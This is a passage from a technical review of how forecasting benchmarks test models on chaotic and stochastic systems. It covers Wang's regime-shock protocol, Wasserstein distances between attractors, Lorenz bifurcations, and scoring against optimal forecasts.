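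The context window may also contain the change itself, in which case the data from before the change are misleading. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) compares transformers with the best available methods for this case. If the time of the change is known, this means discarding everything before it and fitting the rest by least squares. If the time is unknown, Bayesian model averaging makes a forecast for each possible change time and averages the forecasts, weighting each by the probability of its change time given the data. Transformers trained on such series matched both methods on regression problems and dynamical systems.

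An average over all test windows can hide this difficulty. If a change falls in the middle of 3,600 test steps and the context is 336 steps long, only about one window in nine has the change in its context. Sorting the windows by the number of steps since the change is more informative because it gives a curve of how quickly the forecasts recover.

When the change falls inside the forecast horizon, the context contains no sign of it, so it is unfair to penalize a point forecast for missing it. The model's uncertainty estimates can still be scored fairly, provided that changes occur at random with a fixed probability and the training data contain enough examples of them. In the switching linear process, for instance, a run under rule 1 has a 54% chance of lasting another ten steps ($0.94^{10}$). A model is overconfident if its forecast distribution ignores the 46% chance of a switch within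 those steps.

### Wang's protocol

Wang places every shock after 35% of the trajectory. Since the first 70% is for training, this is exactly the midpoint of the training data. The main settings are:

| System | Type of change | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lorenz | Parameter shock | $\sigma = 10$, $\rho = 28$, $\beta = 8/3$ | $\sigma = 10.1$, $\rho = 28.1$, $\beta = 8.1/3$ |
| Lorenz | State shock | usual parameters | same parameters, push of 0.9 |
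| Lorenz | Regime replacement | $\rho = 28$ | $\rho = 28.1$, start moved by 0.002 |
| Rössler | Parameter shock | $a = b = 0.2$, $c = 5.7$ | $a = b = 0.25$, $c = 5.75$ |
| Lorenz-96 | Regime replacement | $F = 8$ | $F = 9$, new start |
| Chua | Regime replacement | usual parameters | same parameters, new start |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck | Parameter shock | $\mu = 0$ | $\mu = 0.5$ |
| Double well | Parameter shock | $a = 1.5$, $s = 0.25$ | $a = 1.0$, $s = 0.35$ |
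| GARCH | Parameter shock | $\omega = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.06$, $\beta = 0.90$ | $\omega = 0.03$, $\alpha = 0.15$, $\beta = 0.70$ |

The names of the types do not reliably indicate how severe they are. For the Lorenz system, the regime replacement is milder than the parameter shock because it changes only $\rho$, while the shock also changes $\sigma$ and $\beta$. The new starting point matters little, because even a displacement of 0.002 grows to the size of the attractor's usual swings within about nine time units.

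In the Lorenz runs, the shock comes at step 12,600 and the test data begin at about step 32,400, so every test window lies wholly in the second regime. The protocol measures whether training data from an older, slightly different system worsen forecasts of the present one. This situation is common in practice and worth testing, but the protocol does not test how well a model handles a change that is absent from its training data.

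*LISA* (Candañedo, 2026) uses the same system for a much harsher test. The training data come only from the usual parameters and the test data only from a second regime, for example $\sigma = 16$, $\rho = 50$ and $\beta = 3$. The centres of the two wings rise from $z = 27$ to $z = 49$, which is above the highest point the trajectory reaches in training (about 48). Candañedo rescales all the data with the mean and standard deviation of the training data alone, which avoids leaking information about the new regime. The design suits LISA, which is a method for correcting a trained model from its context window. But the values and the equations are both unfamiliar in the test, so if a model fails, we can't tell which change caused it.

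### How large is a change?

The shifts in the two Lorenz experiments clearly differ in size, but most shifts are harder to compare. Wang's shock raises the Lorenz parameter $\rho$ by 0.4% and the Rössler parameter $a$ by 25%, but these percentages do not show which system changed more. A percentage change is undefined for the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck mean, which moves from 0 to 0.5.

A better yardstick is how far the change moves the system's long-run behaviour. In 2015 the climate scientist Michael Ghil proposed measuring the Wasserstein distance between the invariant measures before and after the change. *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (2019) explains the idea with earthworks: the distance reflects the least work needed to move the soil from one trench so that it exactly fills another. After dividing the state space into cells with centres $x_i$, one common version is

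$$W(P, Q) = \Big(\min_{\gamma} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\, |x_i - x_j|^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share of the total that goes from cell $i$ in the old measure $P$ to cell $j$ in the new measure $Q$. The result is in the same units as the data. Dividing it by the data's standard deviation gives a number that is comparable between systems.

*Detecting changes in forced climate attractors with Wasserstein distance* (Robin, Yiou and Naveau, 2017) uses a pattern of black squares on a grid to show why a cell-by-cell comparison is inadequate. Moving the whole pattern one square to the left gives a cell-by-cell distance of 3.74, while rotating and mirroring it gives only 3.46, because one square happens to overlap with the original. The Wasserstein distances are 1 and 3.27, which fits the visual impression that the one-square move is the smaller change.

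Two finite samples from the same attractor never coincide, so the distance between them is above zero even if nothing has changed. Robin and colleagues therefore measure how large this distance gets by chance. They use Lorenz's 1984 model of the atmosphere, with a forcing of 11.5 for winter and 7.5 for summer. For each season, they run many copies of the model from random starting states for 365 time units and record the final states as one sample. They repeat this to obtain 50 samples per season, then compare the winter–summer distances with the winter–winter and summer–summer ones. They count the change as detected only if the distances between seasons are clearly larger. Recording many copies at one moment also works for a gradual drift, where an average over a single long run would mix states produced under different rules.

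The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck shock moves the whole distribution by 0.5, so the distance is exactly 0.5, slightly more than one standard deviation. Wang's Lorenz parameter shock moves the centres of the wings by about 0.14, or 2% of a standard deviation. If the rest of the attractor moves by a similar amount, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck shock is dozens of times larger when measured in standard deviations.

The distance does not reflect changes in speed, because an invariant measure describes where a system spends its time, not how fast it moves. Doubling the right-hand side of all three Lorenz equations would send the state along the same paths at twice the speed. The invariant measure would stay the same, but a forecast of fixed length would cover twice as many Lyapunov times.

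Wang's double-well shock is less extreme. The wells move from ±1.22 to ±1 and widen a little, which shifts the distribution of states by a distance of about 0.24, half that of the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck shock. But by the standard formula for escape over a barrier, the average time between crossings falls from about 200 million time units to about 260. Six of the seven models in Wang's comparison have errors at least ten times higher after the shock. To capture such changes, an experimenter can compare the distributions of short stretches of the series as well as of single states.

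A change also has to be large compared with the variation between test segments. Wang's Rössler test data cover 36 time units, in which the system goes round its attractor only about six times. DLinear's error on this system rises from 5.4 to 28.7 after the parameter shock. Some of that increase may come from the change in parameters, and some from how many of the tall spikes in $z$ fall within those six turns. In the double well, the process should cross between the wells only about five to ten times in the test segment after the shock. Wang also ran a regime replacement with the same new parameters. At a horizon of 64 steps, four pretrained models that had no training on either series had errors 29% to 42% lower after the regime replacement than after the parameter shock. The process was the same in both tests, so nearly all of this difference must come from the particular trajectories.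 Only adding more trajectories reduces this variation, since retraining a model with a new random seed has no effect on it.

### Crossing a bifurcation

Within the chaotic range, the long-run behaviour of the Lorenz system changes gradually with its parameters. *On the recurrence and robust properties of Lorenz'63 model* (2011) proves this for a simplified map derived from the system. Under suitable conditions, a slight change in the forcing changes the map's invariant measure only slightly. An experimenter can therefore make the distribution shift as small as desired by making the parameter shock small.

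This is no longer true at a bifurcation such as the one at $\rho \approx 24.06$. The chaotic attractor exists slightly above that value, but slightly below it practically every trajectory ends up in one of the two resting states, and the invariant measure shrinks from a butterfly shape to a point. By a rough estimate, the Wasserstein distance between the measures on either side is about 18, however small the step across the threshold.

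Trede and colleagues describe the difference in terms of topological equivalence. Two systems are equivalent if a continuous, reversible deformation of the state space turns the trajectories of one into those of the other and keeps their direction. A resting state and a butterfly-shaped chaotic attractor are therefore not equivalent. Taken strictly, this criterion is too fine for the Lorenz system, because even two chaotic attractors at neighbouring values of $\rho$ usually differ in which exact sequences of left and right turns are possible, and so are not equivalent. For a forecasting test, it matters more whether the number and kind of attractors change.

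The Lorenz system has two thresholds in $\rho$, at 24.06 and 24.74, and between them its earlier state determines whether it is chaotic or at rest. In *Transient dynamics of the Lorenz system with a parameter drift*, Cantisán, Seoane and Sanjuán (2020) set $\rho$ to 24.5 and started 100,000 trajectories from a large sphere around the attractors. About 20% came to rest and 80% stayed chaotic. So if $\rho$ falls from 28 to 24.5, a trajectory on the chaotic attractor can remain chaotic even though the resting states have become stable. The chaos is lost only when $\rho$ falls below 24.06, and a system at rest stays at rest until $\rho$ exceeds 24.74.

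The upper threshold also depends on the other parameters. *History-Dependent Dynamical Invariants in the Lorenz System* (2025) gives the formula

$$\rho_H = \frac{\sigma(\sigma + \beta + 3)}{\sigma - \beta - 1}.$$

Wang's parameter shock raises the threshold from 24.74 to 24.93, which is still well below $\rho = 28.1$. Candañedo's values of $\sigma$ and $\beta$ raise it to 29.3, so the resting states would have become stable if $\rho$ had stayed at 28. Moving $\rho$ to 50 keeps the second regime above the threshold. However, a value well above the threshold does not guarantee chaos. *A bifurcational geometric approach to the problem of chaos transition* (2013) explains that, at the usual $\sigma$ and $\beta$, the Lorenz attractor is the only stable behaviour up to $\rho \approx 30.1$, and beyond that chaotic and periodic ranges alternate. Experimenters who choose large shocks should therefore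 calculate the Lyapunov exponent of the new regime.

A bifurcation may take a long time to show up in the data. When Cantisán and colleagues lowered $\rho$ from 24.5 by 0.001 per time unit, the trajectories stayed chaotic until $\rho$ had reached 23.07 on average. At a rate of 0.01, they stayed chaotic until 22.32. The chaos therefore lasted about 990 time units after $\rho$ crossed the bifurcation at 24.06 in the slower drift, and about 170 in the faster one. A test segment of 36 time units could easily fall within either period and show no sign of the bifurcation.

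Cantisán and colleagues fit these delays with a law in which the drop in $\rho$ is proportional to the fourth root of the drift rate. They give 24.5 as the starting value for the drop, but this is probably a slip, because the two averages above would then imply coefficients of 8.0 and 6.9, which should be equal under the law. Starting from the bifurcation at 24.06 gives 5.6 and 5.5.

The drift rate also matters when $\rho$ increases. Cantisán and colleagues started trajectories at $\rho = 20$, where all of them would come to rest if $\rho$ stayed fixed, and raised $\rho$ to 24.5 while they were still moving. When $\rho$ rose by 0.01 per time unit, every trajectory came to rest, but at a rate of 0.5, about half ended up on the chaotic attractor. Two drifts with the same first and last values of $\rho$ can therefore produce different kinds of data, so a description of a drift is incomplete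 without its rate.

Crossing a bifurcation can make a test easier. Suppose $\rho$ fell from 28 to 20 at the midpoint of Wang's training data. At $\rho = 20$, all the trajectories that Cantisán and colleagues simulated came to rest within about 140 time units. Wang's test data begin 198 time units after the shock, so all three variables would very probably be constant by then, and a model that repeats the last value would forecast them almost perfectly.

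### Changes that leave no trace

Wang's state shock to the Lorenz system has no lasting effect on the system's behaviour. With $\rho = 28$ there is only one attractor, and the trajectory is nearly back on it within a time unit or two of the shock. After about 2.4 time units, the gap between the shocked and unshocked trajectories has grown as large as the attractor's usual swings. From then on, the two are different samples of the same behaviour, and the test data begin much later.

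A push matters more when a system has several attractors. In the Lorenz system with $\rho$ between 24.06 and 24.74, it can move a chaotic trajectory into the basin (the set of starting points) that leads to a resting state. The motion then dies out permanently, although no parameter has changed. Process noise can also carry the system from one attractor to another. *Computing the quasipotential for highly dissipative and chaotic SDEs* (2018) presents a way to calculate how hard such an escape is.

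The state shock at $\rho = 28$ changes only the sample, so it is a useful control for the parameter shock. The table shows how much each model's mean squared error differs from its error on the unshocked Lorenz system.

| Model | State shock | Parameter shock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fern | −11% | +16% |
| TimeMixer | +13% | +21% |
| PatchTST | +5% | +4% |
| DLinear | −8% | −8% |
| Koopa | +2% | +8% |
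| ModernTCN | +9% | +38% |
| PFNN | +6% | +11% |

Only ModernTCN's increase clearly exceeds these chance differences. DLinear's error falls by the same 8% in both cases, so the new parameters don't explain its improvement after the parameter shock. One state shock gives only a rough idea of the chance variation, and 20 would give a much better one. But on this evidence, changing $\rho$ from 28 to 28.1 midway through the training data does little measurable harm to most of the models.

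The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck shock is invisible for another reason. It moves the mean by more than a standard deviation, and anyone looking at a plot would see it. Yet several models have the same error with and without it:

| Model | Error without the shift | Error with the shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PatchTST | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| Koopa | 0.251 | 0.251 |
| ModernTCN | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| DLinear | 0.234 | 0.239 |
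| PFNN | 0.237 | 0.383 |

The solver's equation implies that, if both runs receive the same random noise, the gap between the shifted and unshifted series is $0.5(1 - 0.9^n)$ after $n$ steps. After 100 steps, the gap is within 0.00002 of 0.5. The test data begin 13,750 steps after the shock, so the test series is effectively the unshifted series plus 0.5.

Many forecasting models subtract the average of each context window, forecast what remains, and add the average back. If the whole window shifts by 0.5, the forecast also shifts by 0.5 and the error does not change. The usual versions of PatchTST, Koopa and ModernTCN normalise this way, but DLinear does not. Wang does not state which models had this step switched on, but it is hard to think of another reason for the identical scores. The scores are still a little surprising, because about 4% of the training windows contain the change and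 so differ by more than a constant. Apparently these windows had too little influence on the trained models to affect the third decimal.

The pretrained models in Wang's later benchmark were not trained on these series, so this small doubt does not apply to them. All four have identical scores with and without the shift, at horizons of 64 and 192 steps, in both mean squared error and CRPS (an error measure for forecasts given as distributions). Subtracting the average would not have completely removed a jump inside a test window, so the identical scores also confirm that the pretrained models were never given data containing the change. Wang's partial explanation for these models' failures under shocks, that attractors change in mid-sequence, therefore cannot be right.

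Normalisation does make a model robust to a change of level, but at a price. Someone who knows $\mu$ can use it in every forecast, whereas a model that normalises has to estimate it from the window. For a window of 336 steps (168 time units), the average has an expected squared error of about

$$\frac{s^2}{\theta^2 T} = \frac{0.09}{0.04 \times 168} \approx 0.013,$$

which adds about 6% to the error of long-range forecasts. The model pays this price whether or not the mean ever moves. PFNN, a model that learns how a system evolves from one state to the next, does not appear to have this protection. Its error rises by 0.146, as much as if its forecasts were nearly 0.4 away from the right level.

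### A checklist for a sound design

- Publish the type of change, the exact step at which it happens, and every parameter before and after. For a gradual drift, add the rate.
- Change one thing at a time where possible. Wang's Lorenz shock alters three parameters, so nobody can tell which of them affected a model.
- Choose the timing to match the claim. A claim that a model adapts to unseen changes needs a new regime that is absent from the training data. Report errors by the number of steps since the change.
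- For changes inside the horizon, draw their times at random from a stated distribution, include examples in the training data, and score the stated uncertainty.
- Measure the distance between the invariant measures before and after, and compare it with the distance between repeated samples of the same regime. Do the same for short stretches of the series, to catch changes in speed or order.
- Find out what kind of behaviour lies on each side of the change. This means locating nearby bifurcations, checking for other attractors, and plotting the test data to see whether the expected behaviour has actually begun.
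- Generate many pairs of trajectories that share their starting state and random pushes and differ only in the change. For chaotic systems, add pairs that differ only by a tiny state shock, which show how much the scores vary by chance.
- Train another copy of each model entirely on the new regime, because the shock may alter how hard the system is to forecast. Wang's GARCH shock lowers the average variance from 0.25 to 0.20, and the errors of all seven models fall.
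- Before running the full experiment, add a constant to a few test windows and multiply others by a constant. If a model's forecasts change by exactly the same constant, a shift of that kind cannot test what the model has learned.

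## Scoring forecasts against the known process

Two scores can disagree about which model forecasts a system better. Wang ran four models on the unshocked Lorenz system with a horizon of 720 steps, about 6.5 Lyapunov times. TimeMixer had a mean squared error of 50.7 and Fern one of 63.5. Wang also measured how closely the forecasts as a set resembled the true futures as a set, without matching each forecast to its own future. Fern did better on that measure, scoring 4.9 against TimeMixer's 10.4 (lower is better). Such numbers are easier to interpret alongside the scores of a forecaster with no skill and of the best possible forecaster, both of which can be calculated when the process is known.

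### Squared error on a chaotic system

For a forecast $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_H$ of the true values $y_1, \dots, y_H$, the mean squared error is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(\hat y_h - y_h)^2,$$

averaged over all test windows and coordinates. It compares values at the same moment only, so a forecast with the right shape at the wrong time can do very badly. In Wang's example, forecasting 1, 2, 3, 4 when the truth is 0, 1, 2, 3 costs 1, and the same one-step slip on the steeper series 0, 2, 4, 6 costs 4.

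In a chaotic system, every forecast eventually gets the timing wrong. Suppose $y$ is the true value so far ahead that the context window no longer helps, even though the forecaster knows the invariant measure. Let $m$ be the mean of that measure and $V$ its variance. A forecaster who always predicts $m$ has an expected squared error of $V$. Now take a model that simulates the system perfectly but starts from a slightly wrong state. Far enough ahead, its forecast $\hat y$ is an independent draw from the same invariant measure, and its expected error is

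$$E(\hat y - y)^2 = E(\hat y - m)^2 + E(y - m)^2 - 2E(\hat y - m)(y - m) = 2V,$$

because the last term is zero for independent draws. The perfect simulator therefore scores twice as badly as a flat line.

Weather forecasters have known this for decades. *Forecast error growth* (2024) traces the result for the flat line to work by Leith in 1974, and *Asymptotic behavior of the forecast-assimilation process with unstable dynamics* (2022) gives the factor of two for a single forecast. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) uses this factor to check the model. If a model produces realistic weather, its root-mean-square error should level off at $\sqrt 2$ times that of the flat line. An error that levels off lower suggests that the simulated weather has become too smooth.

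If a forecast has the same mean and variance $V$ as the truth, and a correlation of $r$ with it, its expected squared error is $2V(1 - r)$. Always forecasting the mean gives an error of $V$, so the varying forecast is better only while $r$ is above 0.5. A model trained to minimise squared error therefore learns to shrink its forecasts towards the mean as they become less certain. This shrinkage is optimal for squared error, but the resulting curves leave the attractor.

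For the Lorenz system, most of $V$ follows from the equations. Over a long run, the average rate of change of any bounded quantity is zero. Applying this to $z$ and to $x^2$ gives

$$\langle x^2\rangle = \langle xy\rangle = \beta\langle z\rangle,$$

where the brackets mark long-run averages, and applying it to $y^2 + z^2$ gives

$$\langle y^2\rangle = \rho\beta\langle z\rangle - \beta\langle z^2\rangle.$$

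Only the mean and variance of $z$, about 23.55 and 74.3, have to come from a simulation. They give variances of 62.8 for $x$ and 81 for $y$, so the average variance across the three variables is about 73. A constant forecast at the mean therefore has a mean squared error of about 73 per variable, and an independent path on the correct attractor has about 146.

Wang does not report these two reference values, which change how some of the published errors should be read. At a horizon of 336 steps, Wang gives PFNN an error of 198, which is worse than copying a randomly chosen stretch of the true attractor. Wang also writes that TimeMixer and PatchTST are reduced to guessing the mean at 192 steps, but their errors at that horizon are 16.9 and 6.9, far below the 73 expected from guessing the mean. They approach 73 only at 336 steps, where they are 56.0 and 61.0. In the later benchmark, Wang describes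 the pretrained models as collapsing to the mean at long horizons, but at 192 steps all four have errors between 91 and 93, above the 73 expected. A test segment's variance can differ somewhat from 73, but errors this high suggest that the models were still forecasting large swings at the wrong times.

The disagreement at 720 steps probably arose because TimeMixer's forecasts were closer to the mean, which lowers the squared error but makes them less like real Lorenz trajectories. The evidence for a difference in squared error is weak in any case, since TimeMixer's standard error over four training seeds was 15.2.

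### How long a forecast stays usable

Valid prediction time avoids the problem by scoring only the part of the forecast before it fails. With $E_s$ as the error at step $s$ and $\epsilon$ as a tolerance,

$$\text{VPT} = \max\{t : E_s < \epsilon \ \text{ for all } s \le t\}.$$

Durstewitz and colleagues print the formula without the "for all" condition. Taken literally, their version would give credit to a forecast that had gone wrong long before and then happened to cross the true path again.

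Because researchers choose the tolerance themselves, Durstewitz and colleagues advise great care with the results. While errors grow exponentially, raising the tolerance from 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations adds $\ln(0.5/0.3) \approx 0.5$ Lyapunov times, which is an increase of about 50% for a model that lasts one Lyapunov time but only about 5% for one that lasts ten. Durstewitz and colleagues note that times above ten come only from models trained and tested on completely noise-free data.

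The error measure matters as well. Zhang and Gilpin (2024), in *Zero-Shot Forecasting of Chaotic Systems*, use the symmetric percentage error

$$200 \times \frac{|\hat y - y|}{|\hat y| + |y|}$$

with a tolerance of 30. This depends on where a coordinate has its zero. In the Lorenz system, forecasting $x = 0.2$ when the truth is 0.1 gives 67 and ends the valid period, although the error is about 1% of a standard deviation. Forecasting $z = 31$ when the truth is 40 gives only 25, although the error is more than a standard deviation. Each time the trajectory changes wings, $x$ passes through zero, so the measure is strictest at those moments.

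Wang's effective prediction time uses the absolute error instead, with a tolerance of one standard deviation of the training data. It is computed for each coordinate and then averaged. If the error never exceeds the tolerance, the score is the full horizon, so models with different errors can get the same score when the horizon is short. On the Lorenz system at 96 steps, Fern, TimeMixer and PatchTST all scored the maximum of 96, while their mean absolute errors ranged from 0.33 to 0.83. A flat line at the mean also scores above zero, because the true value often starts within one standard deviation of the mean and stays there for a while.

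### Comparing long-run behaviour

Other scores drop the matching in time altogether. Wang sorts the forecast values and the true values in each window by size and compares them in that order:

$$W^2 = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\hat y_{(h)} - y_{(h)}\right)^2,$$

where $y_{(1)}$ is the smallest value and $y_{(H)}$ the largest. This is the squared Wasserstein distance between the two sets of values. A forecast that runs backwards in time gets a perfect zero.

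Pairing sorted values gives the smallest sum of squares, so $W^2$ cannot exceed the mean squared error. $W^2$ divided by the mean squared error is the fraction of the error that would remain if timing didn't matter. On the Lorenz system at 336 steps, $W^2$ is 4.4 and the mean squared error 21.7 for Fern, compared with 39.3 and 76.6 for DLinear. The two scores are equal for a flat forecast, since sorting a constant changes nothing. They are also equal for Wang's example of 1, 2, 3, 4 against 0, 1, 2, 3, because both sequences are already sorted. $W^2$ therefore penalizes a late forecast of a trend but not of an oscillation.

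The Wasserstein score can be seriously misleading for random processes. The best point forecast for GARCH is always zero, and its expected score is 0.25 on both squared error and the Wasserstein measure. Among the seven models that Wang tested on the unshocked GARCH series, PatchTST had the highest squared error (0.271) but the lowest, and therefore best, Wasserstein score (0.174). Its forecasts apparently fluctuated like real returns without being related to them. PatchTST also had the worst squared error and the best Wasserstein score on the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck series. The Wasserstein score makes sense for simulated paths that are meant to look real, but not for forecasts of the average, which should be smoother than the data.

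To compare whole attractors, Durstewitz and colleagues recommend letting the model run freely for at least 1,000 to 10,000 steps and discarding the initial transient. One measure, state-space divergence, divides the state space into cells and compares the share of time that the true system ($p_k$) and the model ($q_k$) spend in each:

$$D = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The divergence is zero when the model and the true system have the same share of their states in every cell. With 30 bins per coordinate, the Lorenz system needs 27,000 cells, more than a run of 10,000 steps could fill. If the model misses a cell that the true system visits, the divergence becomes infinite. Using fewer cells avoids this but blurs the fine structure of the attractor. Zhang and Gilpin place a small bell curve at every point instead of counting cells, but this requires choosing the curve's width. The divergence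 doesn't depend on the order of the states, so shuffling a trajectory would not change it.

The power-spectrum distance covers some of what is missing. A power spectrum shows how much of a series' variance belongs to each frequency $\omega$. With both spectra, $f$ and $g$, scaled to a total of 1, the Hellinger distance is

$$H = \sqrt{1 - \int \sqrt{f(\omega)\,g(\omega)}\;d\omega},$$

which runs from 0 for identical spectra to 1 for spectra with no frequency in common. The scaling removes the overall amplitude, so a series with the right rhythms at half the size still scores zero. So does a phase-scrambled copy of the kind Gilpin used to find dominant timescales, although scrambling destroys the structure of the attractor. The result also depends on how strongly the experimenter smooths the spectra beforehand. Durstewitz and colleagues admit that this, like the choice of cells, makes scores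 hard to compare between studies.

Lyapunov exponents measure whether the model is chaotic to the right degree. At each step, a matrix $J_t$ of derivatives describes how small displacements of the state grow or shrink. The exponents are

$$\lambda_i = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\ln\sigma_i\left(J_T J_{T-1}\cdots J_1\right),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the product's $i$-th singular value, its stretching factor in one direction. The score is the difference between the model's exponents and the true ones. A model can have the right exponents and an attractor in the wrong place.

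The exponents also give an estimate of the attractor's dimension, named after Kaplan and Yorke. For the Lorenz system they must add up to $-(\sigma + 1 + \beta) = -13.67$. The largest is 0.906 and the second is zero, so the third is −14.57, and the dimension is

$$2 + \frac{0.906}{14.57} \approx 2.06.$$

The error in dimension is a weak test for the Lorenz system, because a model whose trajectories lay on a flat sheet would have a dimension of 2 and an error of only 0.06. Zhang and Gilpin estimate the dimension from the forecasts themselves, by measuring how the number of neighbouring points grows with distance. This method needs no derivatives, but noise raises the estimate because it spreads the points in every direction.

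### Scoring a forecast distribution

Many models forecast a distribution for each future value. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares its cumulative distribution function $F$ with the value $y$ that occurred:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \left(F(u) - \mathbf 1[u \ge y]\right)^2 du = E|X - y| - \tfrac12 E|X - X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term on the right is the average distance from the truth, and the second gives credit for spread. A forecast that puts all its weight on one value has no spread, and its CRPS is just the absolute error. On average, nobody can improve their score by stating a distribution other than the true one.

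Even a perfect forecast has a CRPS above zero if the future is uncertain. If the outcome is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, that forecast's expected CRPS is $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, or about $0.56\sigma$. The score mixes errors of location with errors of spread, and coverage tests can separate the two. CRPS also scores each future step separately, so two models with the same distribution at every step get the same CRPS, even if one generates smooth paths and the other generates paths that jump at random.

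### The optimal forecast

These scores need to be compared with the optimal forecast's score to show how much better a forecast could have been. For squared error, the optimal forecast is the mean of the possible futures given the context window, and the lowest achievable error is the expected variance of those futures. For absolute error, it is their median (*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, 2026). The mean and median can be far apart. If the double-well process has a 60% chance of being near 1 and a 40% chance of being near −1, the mean is about 0.2, where the process hardly ever is, while the median lies inside the right-hand well.

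Several recent benchmarks provide an ideal forecast or a minimum error to score against. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) generates series from 28 processes with known ideal forecasts. For a random walk, the ideal forecast is the last observed value, with uncertainty that grows with the square root of the number of steps ahead. *SynTSBench* (2025) divides each series into a predictable and an unpredictable part and takes the unpredictable part as the minimum error. This works for noise added to a fixed signal. An autoregression has no fixed division, because each random shock, once observed, helps predict later values, so the minimum error depends on the forecast horizon.

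How to calculate the optimal forecast depends on the process. For a linear process with known parameters, such as the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, it is a formula. For the switching linear process, the forecaster also has to work out which rule is active, and a filter does this step by step. It starts with a probability $p(i)$ for each rule. When the next value arrives, it multiplies each probability by how likely that value was under the rule,

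$$p(i) \;\propto\; p(i)\;\mathcal N\!\left(x_{t+1};\, A_i x_t,\, Q_i\right),$$

rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and then applies the known switching probabilities. With Wang's unshocked settings, a move from 0 to 1 is about 2,000 times as likely under rule 2 as under rule 1, so a single such step practically settles the question. A move from 0 to 0.1 is only 2.4 times as likely under rule 1, and it takes several small moves in a row to be confident. The forecast is the average of the two rules' forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. If the measurements are noisy too, the number of possible histories doubles with every step, and the filter has to be approximated.

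For a chaotic system, the forecaster can run an ensemble, a large set of simulations that each start from a state consistent with the context window. Their average is the optimal point forecast, and their spread is the optimal measure of uncertainty. At long lead times, the average approaches the long-run mean, with an error of $V$, while each simulation has an error of $2V$. *Spread/Error relationship and spatial error structure of precipitation ensemble nowcasting* (2026) describes the same factor of two for the difference between two members of a rainfall ensemble.

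In Wang's noise-free Lorenz data, the context window determines the state to about six decimal places. An error of that size grows to less than 0.001 over 720 steps, so nearly all of TimeMixer's error of 50.7 and Fern's error of 63.5 was avoidable in principle.

The reference forecast must not use more information than the model has. *Beyond Average Error through Oracle-Informed Stress Tests for Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) calculates an "oracle" forecast at each point where a forecast begins. The oracle infers Markov regimes and GARCH volatility from past observations only, but it reads some other components, such as lasting changes of level, directly from the generator's hidden state. The paper acknowledges that the gap between the model and the oracle then partly reflects information the model could never have had.

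Excess error is the model's error minus that of the optimal forecast. *Wild refitting for black box prediction* (2025) gives the formal definition for squared error. If $f$ is the model's forecast and $f^*$ the optimal one,

$$E(y - f)^2 - E(y - f^*)^2 = E(f - f^*)^2.$$

The right-hand side follows because the optimal forecast's error averages to zero for any given context, so it is uncorrelated with $f - f^*$. Excess error is therefore never negative on average. On a finite test set, the measured difference on the left can still be negative by chance. *CausalNTP* (2026), which trains models on noisy data and tests them on clean data, reports excess error because the optimal error varies from one test set to the next.

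The right-hand side is often better to compute. It compares two forecasts without using the random future outcome, so the result has much less random variation.

### How much one test path can show

The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck series shows how large that luck can be. Wang does not report the optimal error, but it follows from the published settings. With $\theta = 0.2$ and a step of 0.5, the solver produces the autoregression

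$$x_{n+1} = 0.9\,x_n + \eta_n,$$

where $\eta_n$ has variance $0.09 \times 0.5 = 0.045$. The long-run variance is $0.045/(1 - 0.81) = 0.237$. The optimal forecast $h$ steps ahead is $0.9^h x_n$, with an expected squared error of $0.237\,(1 - 0.81^h)$. This averages 0.221 over the first 64 steps and 0.232 over 192.

At 64 steps, Wang reports errors of 0.195 for Fern and 0.200, 0.219, 0.228 and 0.245 for the four pretrained models. The three lowest are below the optimum. No model can beat the optimum on average, so the test path must have been calmer than usual.

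The test segment has 2,500 steps, but neighbouring values are correlated. For an autoregression with coefficient $\phi$, the relative standard error of the average squared deviation over $N$ steps is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\cdot\frac{1 + \phi^2}{1 - \phi^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{2500}\times\frac{1.81}{0.19}} \approx 0.087.$$

The segment contains about as much information as 260 independent values. At long horizons the optimal forecast is nearly zero, so its score varies by about 9% across paths of this length, typically between 0.20 and 0.24. All five published errors lie within 1.4 standard errors of the optimum.

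The ranking is still of some use, because all the models forecast the same path and a calm path lowers every score. Its reliability depends on how much the difference between two models' scores varies from path to path. Suppose one model forecasts optimally and another is always too high by 0.07. The second model's expected error is larger by $0.07^2 \approx 0.005$, the same as the gap between Fern and the best pretrained model. But the average of a 2,500-step path has a standard error of 0.042, and a path that runs high favors the second model. The measured gap therefore has a standard deviation of $2 \times 0.07 \times 0.042 \approx 0.006$ across paths, and the worse model scores better on about one path in five.

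The same calculation for the gap of 0.05 between the first and last models gives a standard error of about 0.02. That gap is probably real, but the first two models could almost as easily rank in the opposite order. Assuming a constant offset is pessimistic, because errors that vary from window to window would partly cancel.

The lowest possible expected CRPS is also above zero here. The optimal forecast averages about 0.264 over 64 steps, and the published values for the five models range from 0.263 to 0.306, which would look like failure if a perfect model were expected to score near zero.

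### How much of a rise in error is avoidable

On the double well, the parameter shock increased nearly every model's errors at least tenfold. Wang lists this among the failures under changing conditions, but the shock also made the system itself far less predictable, by an amount that can be calculated. Wang does not give the figures below.

After the shock, $a = 1$ and $s = 0.35$, and the solver's equation is

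$$x_{n+1} = 1.5\,x_n - 0.5\,x_n^3 + 0.247\,\xi_n.$$

We can find the process's long-run behaviour by dividing the line into points 0.2 apart, computing the probability of moving from each point to every other in one step, and repeating the step many times. The long-run variance is 0.83. The process hops to the other well with a probability of about 0.55% per step, or once in 180 steps, compared with about once in 5,000 to 10,000 steps before the shock. A test segment of 2,500 steps should therefore contain about 14 hops, somewhat more than the earlier rough estimate of five to ten.

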